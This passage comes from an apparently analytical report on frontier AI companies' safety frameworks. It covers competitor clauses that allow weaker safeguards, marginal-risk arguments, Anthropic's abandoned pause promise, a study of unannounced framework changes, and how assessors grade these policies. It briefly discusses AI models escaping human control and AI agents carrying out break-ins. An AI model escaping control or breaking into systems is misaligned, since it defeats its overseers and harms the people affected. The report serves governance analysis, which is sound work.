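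| Rivals with strong safety measures (since 2026) | Strong evidence that all relevant rivals can argue that risk is contained | Anthropic | Safeguards must rise to the rivals' level, with a delay if needed | No separate announcement required | The rivals' overall level of protection |
| General upleveling (since 2026) | One rival has a better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Anthropic | Anthropic makes a significant effort to match it | No separate announcement required | Same ASL-3 protections |
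| Marginal risk in Anthropic's Risk Reports (since 2026) | Industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on rivals' risks | Executives, plus the board and Trust if the argument plays a major role | Anthropic may continue despite the risk | Comparison with rivals and an account of its advocacy | Same ASL-3 protections |

In every row, the company that benefits from the clause also decides whether it applies. Anthropic's board and Trust add a check in one case, but no provision requires a regulator, an auditor or the rival to confirm the comparison. The companies would need outside confirmation most when a rival keeps its best model private.

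The conditions for using the permissions are also easier to meet than the conditions that trigger the promises. One careless rival is enough for OpenAI to consider lowering its safeguards, and was enough for Anthropic under version 2.0. Anthropic's commitment to match careful rivals' safeguards, with a delay if necessary, applies only if all its rivals are careful. General upleveling is the only clause that lets a single good example raise the standard, and it has the mildest consequence.

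### Whether a developer has used one

In their main public accounts of these policies, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported lowering its safeguards under a competitor clause. The evidence is more direct for Anthropic, which explained its new policy in February 2026 by describing a situation in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue without strong protections. It said this situation "has not yet arisen", and kept that sentence in July. On its page recording changes to the policy, last updated in May, Anthropic attributes none of them to a particular competitor's conduct.

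Anthropic cited the need for collective action when it rewrote the whole policy, but it did not use the footnote in version 2.0, which applied only if a rival had passed a threshold or was about to. Anthropic changed its policy before that situation arose, so it never had to show that any particular competitor had met the footnote's conditions.

OpenAI would have to publicly acknowledge any adjustment it made under section 4.3. In its best-documented decision about a dangerous model, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards when Astra looked as if it might be Critical, and did not cite a rival's conduct as a reason to do less.

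The less prominent rule in section 4.2 applies without OpenAI having to invoke it. The Safety Advisory Group is supposed to consider rivals' models whenever it judges the safeguards on a High or Critical model. If the group followed the framework, it considered them before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in 2025.

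## Whether a rival's conduct justifies weaker safeguards

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported using a competitor clause to lower its safeguards, so the dispute is still about whether a company would be right to do it. The argument in favour has five steps:

1. A rival's poorly guarded model already gives people a dangerous capability.
2. Anyone who wants to misuse that capability will choose the least guarded model that has it.
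3. A careful company therefore prevents little harm by guarding its own model well.
4. Caution costs the company time and money, and eventually its influence over how the industry handles safety.
5. It should therefore adjust its safeguards to what its rivals do.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in a GovAI policy brief, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, that at least six companies' frameworks allude to some comparison with rivals' models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic explained why, and both argued that stricter safeguards would do little to reduce the overall risk if a rival lacked them. No company at that time gave the disadvantage of being cautious as a reason. Anthropic did so openly four months later.

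### Whether the two models are substitutes

A company that is first to reach a capability can't use this argument, because no rival's model offers the same thing yet. Other companies have to compare their own model and safeguards with a rival's, which is difficult. Williams and colleagues point out that developers struggle to judge even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. For a rival's model, they may have to rely on press releases and test results that exaggerate what it can do. They may also miss safeguards that the rival keeps confidential. A company that overrates a rival's model or underrates its safeguards will think it can safely weaken its own safeguards.

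Sound comparisons are rare even for models with published weights, which anyone can test. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds minimal risk if it only offers what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere, but finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with the alternatives.

Even if the rival's model is equally capable and less guarded, it may not be a substitute for attackers. It is one only if they know it can help them, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing from using both models together. Switching may be hard if the rival's model needs expensive hardware. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and think the third is unlikely to hold.

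A patient group with technical staff will probably find the weakest model, but a novice may just ask whichever chatbot they already use. OpenAI's High threshold in biology is about people with little training, so an argument that assumes attackers will find the weakest model is weak in one of the cases that matter most.

### How much harm one company can prevent

The third step of the argument concerns marginal risk:

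marginal risk = chance of harm with the model in the world − chance of harm without it

If the yearly chance of a serious attack is 5 percent with only the rival's model available and 5.2 percent with both, the second model's marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends this kind of measure for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, as long as companies express the increase in absolute terms. A 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill far more people. The paper also warns against including models that rivals are expected to release in the baseline, because each company could then behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

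The argument from substitutes works only for deliberate misuse, where an attacker may need just one unguarded model. Harm from accidents depends on how many people use each model. If a rival's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, another company's customers are not at risk, but they would be if their own provider lowered its standards to match. The argument is weaker still for loss of control. If two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one will escape is almost 2 percent, and Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

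The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* compares AI developers to laboratories that alter viruses. It argues that a laboratory with a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic would not be excused just because another was equally careless. It also argues that, with only three to ten frontier developers, each must account for a substantial share of the total risk.

A commenter showed that this does not follow. In the commenter's example, each developer has an 80 percent chance of building an AI system able to kill everyone, any such system has a 10 percent chance of being safe enough, and the first one built determines the outcome. The chance of disaster is 86.4 percent with two developers and 89.3 percent with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The blogger accepted the correction. However, the third developer adds so little risk only because the other two already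 make disaster very likely, so a low marginal risk is poor evidence of safety.

### How small steps add up

A baseline that includes every rival's latest release changes with each new release. In the hypothetical example below, four companies each allow themselves to release a model if it adds no more than half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe.

| Release | Yearly chance afterwards | Rise since the last release (points) | Rise since the start (points) |
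|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1.0% | – | – |
| Company A | 1.4% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Company B | 1.8% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Company C | 2.2% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Company D | 2.6% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Company A again | 3.0% | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Every release meets the limit if companies compare it with the world just before that release, but only the first would if they compared them all with the world before the first release. The risk triples without anyone breaking the rule, and a company could make a large step acceptable by dividing it into several releases.

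Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that companies use different baselines, including human performance, their own earlier models and competitors' models, which makes an industry-wide rise in risk harder to detect. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are also inconsistent about whether their baseline includes existing AI systems.

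However, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a fixed baseline could handicap a developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. In the example, company D would have to hold back its model because A, B and C had already used up the allowance, even if D was the most careful of the four.

Companies could avoid much of this difficulty by publishing how much risk has risen both since the last release and since the start. Anthropic's Risk Reports are a step towards this, because they have to cover the overall risk as well as the company's own share.

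### Whether staying ahead of the rival is enough

OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards more protective than those of the rival it is responding to, so as to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety." To test that promise, suppose three companies start with safeguards that stop 95 of every 100 attempts at misuse. Company A then weakens its safeguards twice. Each time, B and C weaken theirs in response but keep them more protective than A's.

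| Company | Attempts stopped at the start | After A's first cut and the responses | After A's second cut and the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 60 | 30 |
| B | 95 | 70 | 40 |
| C | 95 | 65 | 35 |

B and C keep the promise throughout, but their safeguards end up stopping fewer than half of the attempts. The promise does prevent them from becoming the least careful company. If every developer followed it, nobody could start the decline, because a company can only use the clause to respond to a rival with weaker safeguards. But a single developer that doesn't follow the promise can start the decline, and each time it weakens its safeguards further, the others are allowed to weaken theirs further too.

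OpenAI's condition on overall risk could stop the decline only if the company counted all the increases in risk since a fixed date. If it compared each adjustment with the level of risk just after the rival's latest cut, it could allow several small increases in a row. The clause does not specify which comparison OpenAI would use.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, said of OpenAI's 2025 framework that "the race to the bottom is speeding up", as Goldman and Kahn reported. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the clause showed that none of the company's safety promises were fixed and that competitive pressure governed its decisions. Tegmark and Marcus overlook the clause's conditions, which would rule out copying a careless rival. But they are right that safeguards could decline, because the conditions leave room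 for this to happen gradually.

### What caution costs a company

Anthropic's main argument in 2026 was about the fourth step. It wrote in version 3.0 of its policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this passage alongside a remark to Time by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

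Anthropic has long hoped for a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company pushes its rivals to be careful too. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that competition can improve safety when customers notice a problem, such as an unreliable model. Customers are much less likely to notice weak protection against the theft of model weights, so competition gives companies less reason to improve it.

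How far caution sets a company back also depends on the precaution. A pause of a year or more could easily lose a company its place among the leaders. Filters for dangerous biology are a much smaller setback, and Anthropic was still one of the leading developers a year after it introduced them. The fourth step is therefore a good reason not to promise long pauses unilaterally, but it does little to justify weakening ordinary safeguards.

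Weakening safeguards could also be expensive. Williams and colleagues suggest that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that a company might be legally liable if it recognised a danger, guarded against it and then stopped because a rival was careless. They compare this to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

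### Karnofsky's case against hard commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends it mainly as a correction of design flaws. He thinks a rigid promise is useful only if the company has predicted the future well enough to make the right one. Otherwise it can force staff to work on the wrong things, or encourage them to follow a rule's wording while missing its purpose.

Karnofsky's example of a good target is stopping people from tricking Anthropic's models into helping with biological weapons, which was difficult but achievable and required many teams to cooperate. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would also need protection against state-backed hackers within two years, but he saw no way to secure the weights that quickly without stopping development or slowing it drastically. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely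 to work or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He compares this with running, where he would get a faster time by trying to beat his own record than the world record.

He also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone while the evidence of danger is ambiguous. He expects that if Anthropic stopped work then, it would look alarmist and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would simply see a rival's pause as an opportunity, so he does not consider the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer that all of them held back but each is tempted to cheat.

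Karnofsky thinks a pause by Anthropic alone could be the right choice in some circumstances, but he doesn't think he can describe those circumstances well enough in advance to base a promise on them.

He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause, and wishes the first policy had not given that impression so strongly. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies before he joined the company, and he accepts some responsibility for targets that turned out to be unrealistic. He also acknowledges that the new policy cannot by itself ensure that a company writes a good Risk Report. He is relying on outsiders to compare the reports and put pressure on companies whose reports are poor.

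Karnofsky makes a strong case against promising a level of security that nobody knows how to reach in time, but his argument gives less support to making safeguards depend on rivals, because a company can choose achievable targets without considering its competitors. His point about uncertainty also weakens the marginal-risk argument, because if Anthropic can't tell how dangerous its own model is, it will struggle to show that the model adds only a little to the danger from other developers' models.

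### Broken promises and trust

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, separates whether Anthropic should have changed its policy from whether it broke a promise. He credits the company for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. But he thinks people had relied on the old promise, and that breaking it made future cooperation harder between developers and with governments.

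He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and takes a similar view. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wants the company held accountable. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had told a critic in writing that the conditions under which Anthropic committed to pausing were "very clear". Hubinger has since replied that he was describing what the policy required, not predicting that Anthropic would never change it.

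Karnofsky had complained that people treated any loosening of the policy as dishonourable. Mowshowitz answers that the promise was supposed to work through this reaction. No court or regulator would have enforced it, so the main consequence of breaking it was people's anger, and a company that asks them not to be angry is asking to break its promise without consequences.

Mowshowitz also fears that Anthropic will be able to excuse almost any risk by pointing to a worse competitor. He has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if the company accepts a real disadvantage by pausing for a long time. Anthropic's suspension of some training and testing in the summer of 2026 lasted only weeks and probably doesn't meet that test.

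Some people outside Anthropic supported the change. A researcher known as davidad argued that voluntary slowdowns made sense in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement, but that this outcome was no longer plausible. Sam Bowman of Anthropic agreed with that part of his argument and said the company had misjudged how favourable the political conditions would be.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, objected to making commitments conditional at all. He wrote that the point of a commitment is that others can rely on it "when the environment is not favourable". He also said that Anthropic's staff had used the policy to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputed parts of this. He said the policy's early versions were very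 ambiguous about what a commitment meant, but agreed that the company and many of its staff, including himself, had made the promises sound much firmer than they were.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's point about reliance matters because companies base their decisions on what they expect from each other. Suppose two developers would both keep strong safeguards if each was confident that the other would. If either suspects that the other will drop them under pressure, it has a reason to drop its own first. A promise to keep safeguards removes that reason only if the other developer believes it will hold when conditions worsen.

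A conditional promise, in which a company keeps its safeguards as long as its rival keeps its own, could also work in principle. It is easier to believe than an unconditional promise because it doesn't require the company to fall behind a careless rival. But each company would have to be able to check what the other was doing, which Anthropic already expects to be difficult.

### Calls to slow down together

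In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for more coordination. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace of progress, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the proposal on evaluators. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, the news agency ANI reported. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that OpenAI was also calling for mandatory national safety rules.

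These calls fit Anthropic's view that developers need to slow down together. They also give some support to Karnofsky's claim that a company is more persuasive when it proposes a truce while in the lead than after falling behind.

Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators before its rivals did, and OpenAI quickly promised to do the same. This weakens the assumption that rivals will behave the same way whatever a company does. Admitting evaluators is a much smaller commitment than a long pause, so this is not evidence that OpenAI would have matched a pause. It does suggest that one company's promise can influence another's. If so, a company that lowers its safeguards may also lead its rivals to lower theirs, and it would have to include that effect in its marginal risk.

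The evaluators could also help companies check what their rivals do. If the same organisations worked inside several companies and could report on their safeguards in comparable terms, a company would no longer have to guess whether a competitor's safeguards were weaker. That would make conditional promises more practical and make it harder for a company to justify lowering its own safeguards by guessing that a rival's were weaker.

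The agreement does not cover the whole industry. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. If Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down while Meta did not, the two companies would again have to decide how much of their lead to give up for safety.

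## How visible the changes are to outsiders, and how assessors grade the frameworks

A rival, a regulator or a customer can rely on a developer's framework only if they notice when it changes. Meta's current framework is more than forty pages long. Few people will compare a document that long with the previous version line by line, so most readers depend on the developer to tell them what changed.

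Developers vary widely in how they disclose changes to their frameworks. Anthropic has published a redline, a copy with every deletion and insertion marked, for five of its eight revisions. OpenAI put a twelve-item change log at the back of version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, and Meta and Microsoft also list their changes in an appendix. Google DeepMind explained version 3.0 in an announcement and added a list of changes to version 3.1. Zhu found no account of the changes for any of xAI's four revisions.

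The Midas Project, a nonprofit, already logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced edits. Zhu's September 2026 study goes further by measuring how much of each revision the developer omits from its own account.

### How Zhu counted silent changes

Zhu split each framework into commitments, which are statements of what the developer will, intends to or may do. Zhu then traced each commitment from one version to the next across twelve revisions by seven developers, and searched the later versions for new commitments. This produced 710 entries.

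A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly the developer is bound, what it will disclose, or what happens as a result. Material changes include replacing "will" with "may" and dropping an item from a list that begins with "including". Rewording a sentence without changing its force is not material, nor is dropping an illustration after "for example". Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if the developer loosened it in one respect, even if it tightened it in another.

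Zhu classified each material change by how the developer's account of the revision described it. A change was "announced" if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was "partially announced" if the account pointed to the commitment, or to the group it belonged to, without making the direction clear. All other changes were "silent".

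Microsoft, for example, only partly announced a change to how often it discusses possible improvements to its framework. It used to promise a discussion every six months, and now promises one at least every twelve. In its change log, the company mentions "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", without saying whether the discussions will become more or less frequent.

Zhu calculates two rates for each revision:

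strict rate = (silent + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

OpenAI made 42 material changes between the Beta version and version 2 of its safety framework. It announced 18, partially announced 14 and did not mention 10. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partially announced ones, is 57 percent (24 of 42). The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 24 percent (10 of 42).

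### What the count found

The table gives Zhu's results, with xAI's four revisions added together. "Weakened" includes commitments that the developer removed, or moved to another document or a non-binding section.

| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
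| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

In the eight revisions that developers published with an account of what had changed, 64 percent of material changes were undisclosed on a strict reading and 30 percent on a lenient one. The lenient reading counts a change as disclosed if the developer pointed to roughly the right part of the framework, even without saying what had changed there.

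Seventy-five percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments, most of which presumably add to what a developer has to do. If they are included, changes that weakened a commitment make up just under half of all material changes.

Google DeepMind's version 3.1 and Meta's version 2 are the main exceptions. Both developers strengthened more commitments than they weakened, and Meta added 57 new ones. Meta's change log still covered its revision poorly. However, about 42 of the 54 changes that Meta did not fully announce were new commitments, so incomplete disclosure does not necessarily mean that a company wanted to hide a change.

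Weakenings were nevertheless silent more often than strengthenings, at 70 percent against 52 percent on the strict reading and 33 percent against 30 percent on the lenient one. Developers therefore mentioned the areas where they had loosened their rules about as often as those where they had tightened them, but they were less likely to make clear that a rule had become weaker.

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. One is specialisation. The people who write a change log know which changes they meant to make, and overlook smaller ones made elsewhere in the document. This would explain why so many changes go unmentioned, but not why weakenings go unmentioned more often. The other is that organisations tend to describe themselves flatteringly to outsiders. Zhu thinks the results fit this explanation better, but does not infer that anyone intended to conceal anything,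 since the writers may simply be enthusiastic about what they have added.

Long explanations did little to reduce the share of silent changes. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words alongside version 3.0 and openly explained why it was giving up its promise to pause, yet 58 of the 86 material changes were silent on the strict reading. For example, it never mentioned that it had removed a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards but did not yet have a defined threshold. The share of silent changes tended to be lower when a developer listed more separate items, although eight revisions are too few to establish this.

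Redlines work better. Zhu checked one of Anthropic's in full, for the revision from 3.0 to 3.1, and found that it marked all five material changes. A reader who relied only on Anthropic's change log and website would have missed two of them or learned about them only vaguely. But a redline gives every edit the same prominence, so the reader still has to work out which ones matter.

Some edits do not come with a new version number. The file for version 1.1 of Meta's framework that was available in February 2025 covered models that matched or exceeded the abilities of existing ones. In March, Meta replaced it with a file, also numbered 1.1, that covered only models that exceeded them.

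### The footnote on fine-tuned models

One change missing from OpenAI's change log is a footnote in version 2 about models that the company makes by altering an existing one. Under the footnote, if the original model was below the High threshold, the altered model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. A developer can alter a model by fine-tuning it (training it further on specialised material), distilling it (training a smaller model to imitate it) or quantising it (storing its weights less precisely so that it is cheaper to run).

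The exemption is defensible because OpenAI may produce many variants of a model, and a quantised copy is unlikely to be more capable than the original. OpenAI also tries to elicit the original's full capabilities in testing, so the results should allow for some later improvement. The exemption is hardest to defend for fine-tuned models, because extra training, for instance on laboratory protocols, could add skills that the original lacked. If the original was just below the High threshold, the fine-tuned model could cross it. The word "ordinarily" allows OpenAI to take precautions with such a model but does not require it to.

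The day after the update, Fortune reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, had criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models and had written that it was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Adler added that he was happy overall to see a new version, which he said had probably taken a lot of work that OpenAI wasn't strictly required to do. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a review on the forum LessWrong, warned readers not to rely on the change log because it was incomplete.

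Adler's complaint is broader than the footnote, which, as Zhu describes it, exempts only models made from a model below High. The exemption has probably become less important since 2025, because OpenAI now treats its leading models as High in biology. But Adler was right about the change log. OpenAI highlighted "stronger requirements" for safeguards and clearer guidance in its announcement, and readers who relied on its summaries would not have known about the exemption.

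OpenAI's footnote was public, and someone who had worked on safety at the company criticised the change in the press in less than two days. Outsiders cannot count on a reader with that background for every revision, especially at smaller developers.

### How reliable the figures are

Zhu wrote the coding rules, had a hypothesis about the result and settled the disputed cases. A Claude model helped with the first round of coding, and other runs and versions of Claude checked it, but no other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, makes Claude, so a check by human coders or another company's models would be especially useful. Zhu has published the material needed for such a check.

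The strict rate has been fairly stable. It was 67 percent before Zhu re-examined 249 disputed entries and 64 percent afterward. Two newer Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries and produced strict rates of 52 and 55 percent, compared with Zhu's 58 percent for the same sample. The lenient rate is much less stable. It fell from 53 to 30 percent during the re-examination, and it depends heavily on whether a vague sentence in an announcement counts as a mention.

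The difference between weakenings and strengthenings also needs some caution, because coding one entry differently could reverse it for some revisions. It appears in seven of the eight revisions with an account, but four of those seven contain four strengthenings or fewer, and OpenAI's contains only two.

The rates also give every commitment the same weight, so the end of Anthropic's promise to pause counts as much as a less frequent review at Microsoft. Splitting a paragraph into more commitments can raise the rate if the developer's account describes the paragraph only in general terms. When Zhu counted sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate was 49 percent and the lenient rate was 20 percent. Nobody has made a similar count for another industry, so it is unclear whether AI developers report their revisions unusually badly.

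The study is therefore good evidence that developers' summaries are incomplete, and that readers have to compare the texts to learn what has changed. It is weaker evidence about how much the omissions matter.

### Scores based on the standards of other industries

Other researchers have graded the frameworks as they stood at a particular time. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI scored all twelve developers on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They adapted the criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the greatest risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

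Assessors score each criterion from 0 percent, if the framework does not mention the subject, to 100 percent, if the commitment is exemplary. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The overall score gives equal weight to how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and organises its decisions.

Anthropic scored 34 percent, OpenAI 33, G42 24, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20, Microsoft and Amazon 18 each, xAI and NVIDIA 16 each, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. The median was 18 percent. Developers could improve a great deal by copying one another, since a framework that combined the best existing provision on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

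No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and none defined acceptable risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity. No company scored above 10 percent for setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. Meta has since included illustrative figures in its 2026 framework.

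No framework scored above 50 percent for its policy on halting development when safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI lost marks because its rule did not cover withdrawing models already in use. Meta lost marks because its rule applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and xAI lost marks because it said only that it "may" shut a system down.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such scores have limits. A company can score well for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high. It can also break its promises, as xAI did when it released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a report on a model's abilities and tests) after committing to share evaluation results. A company may also do more in private than it promises in public. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

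### What the scores show about revisions

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, which allowed them to score the same company twice. Both companies lost marks on several criteria.

In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases to a statement that it may do so.

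Google DeepMind had written that it would update its safety cases as it tested its safeguards and learned more about the threats. In version 3.0 of its framework, it wrote that it may do so "if deemed necessary". The company replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder for outsiders to know who is responsible. It also added a provision allowing it to consider a model's risk relative to competitors' models when deciding on a release.

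The researchers object that when a developer doesn't explain its changes, outsiders can't tell whether it is retreating. It might instead be simplifying its public text while improving its internal procedures, or dropping a promise that turned out to be badly designed. The researchers do not claim that safety at either company got worse. They contrast the lack of explanation with Anthropic's version 3.0, which came with extensive reasons. But while Anthropic explained its central decision thoroughly, by Zhu's count it left many smaller changes unexplained.

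### The Future of Life Institute's grades and METR's comparison

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, a panel of seven academics and policy experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, only four of which concern safety frameworks. The indicators cover six areas, including current harms, governance and preparation for existential risks. The panel used public material and a survey of the companies. Its evidence ended on 3 June, so the grades do not reflect the break-ins by AI agents that came to light that summer.

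Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. No company scored above Anthropic's B- for safety frameworks alone. OpenAI's overall grade fell slightly from the previous edition in December 2025. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. This broadly matches Zhu's finding that Meta added a lot to its framework while xAI mostly loosened its own.

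The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided" promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. At least one reviewer called this moving the goalposts. The finding groups together quite different changes, since Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause, while OpenAI still has its halt rule for Critical models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had set up a lasting alternative.

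The institute also says that the newer frameworks are fuller but have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. It advises Anthropic to reverse its retreat on pausing, and OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also advises Google DeepMind to make clear which internal body can stop a release without top executives' agreement.

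The institute is a campaigning organisation, and its president had criticised OpenAI's competitor clause. It chose the indicators and collected the evidence, but the panel assigned the grades. The panel's individual grades are confidential, so they are harder to check than the scores of Stelling and colleagues, who published a reason for every score.

METR, the evaluation group, takes a third approach in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, first published in August 2024 and updated since. It catalogues what the frameworks have in common without scoring them, which is useful to a company writing its first framework or a legislator who wants to know what is already normal practice. But two frameworks can share an element, such as a condition for halting development, even if one company's condition is far easier to avoid than the other's.

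### Why the grades differ

Five developers appear in both sets of grades.

| Developer | Stelling and colleagues, overall score | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks | Future of Life Institute, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The two scales measure different things, although a score of 34 percent sounds much worse than a B-. Stelling and colleagues deliberately compare young companies with industries that have managed deadly risks for decades, and call their criteria aspirational. The institute's panel members gave letter grades using their own judgement of how much each indicator should count.

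The two assessments also disagree about whether Meta or Google DeepMind is better, partly because they used different evidence. Stelling and colleagues considered only the text of the frameworks, where Meta described possible routes to catastrophe in more detail and Google DeepMind often used words such as "may". The institute's overall grade also reflects research, published test results and conduct, on which Google DeepMind does better. AI Lab Watch, another project that rates developers on a wide range of practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

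This does not explain why the institute's panel also preferred Google DeepMind on safety frameworks alone. The panel could consider newer versions of both companies' frameworks, but without the individual grades it is impossible to say what decided its preference. The gap of one percentage point in the older scores is too small to support a firm ranking.

Anthropic leads both rankings, yet 56 of the 60 changes that version 3.0 made to its existing commitments weakened them. Both can be true because the rankings grade how demanding a framework is at one moment, while Zhu measures how it has changed. A developer that promised more in 2023 also had more to take back. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's version 2.2, which still contained the promise to pause, so their score of 34 percent does not apply to its current policy.

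Anyone who uses these grades should therefore check which version of the framework they refer to. Five of Anthropic's nine versions date from 2026, which is a serious problem for buyers or investors who treat a company's score as permanent.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

California, the European Union and New York have each begun to regulate these documents. None of them forbids a developer to loosen its framework.

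| Rules | What the developer must do after a revision | When |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | Publish the modified framework and a justification, if the change is material | Within thirty days |
| EU code of practice | Include a change log that explains how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office | Within five business days for the AI Office |
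| New York's RAISE Act | Expected to be similar to California's duty, which the final law closely follows | In force from 1 January 2027 |

The EU code also requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least once a year. It limits loosening indirectly, because signatories must keep assessing certain risks, such as harmful manipulation, even if their frameworks drop those risks. California lets developers set their own thresholds.

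The deadlines affect whether anyone outside the company sees a change before a model is released. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, when neither set of rules applied. Under California's law, a company that did the same today could publish its justification three weeks after the launch. Under the EU code, the AI Office would receive the new text the day before the launch, but the text might not be public by then.

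Zhu mainly criticizes California and the EU for requiring developers to explain changes but not to list them all. A company can comply with a sentence like Microsoft's about its "update cadence", which mentions a change without revealing that it weakens a commitment. California's law also doesn't define a material modification. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens that commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline with the important changes labelled would be enough, and Anthropic already does most of this voluntarily for its smaller revisions.

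There is no sign yet that California's law, which took effect in January 2026, has made revisions easier to follow. The strict rate was 60 percent in the three revisions Zhu examined from before then and 67 percent in the five from after. The samples are far too small to show that the law made things worse, and some of the developers may not have been responding to it.

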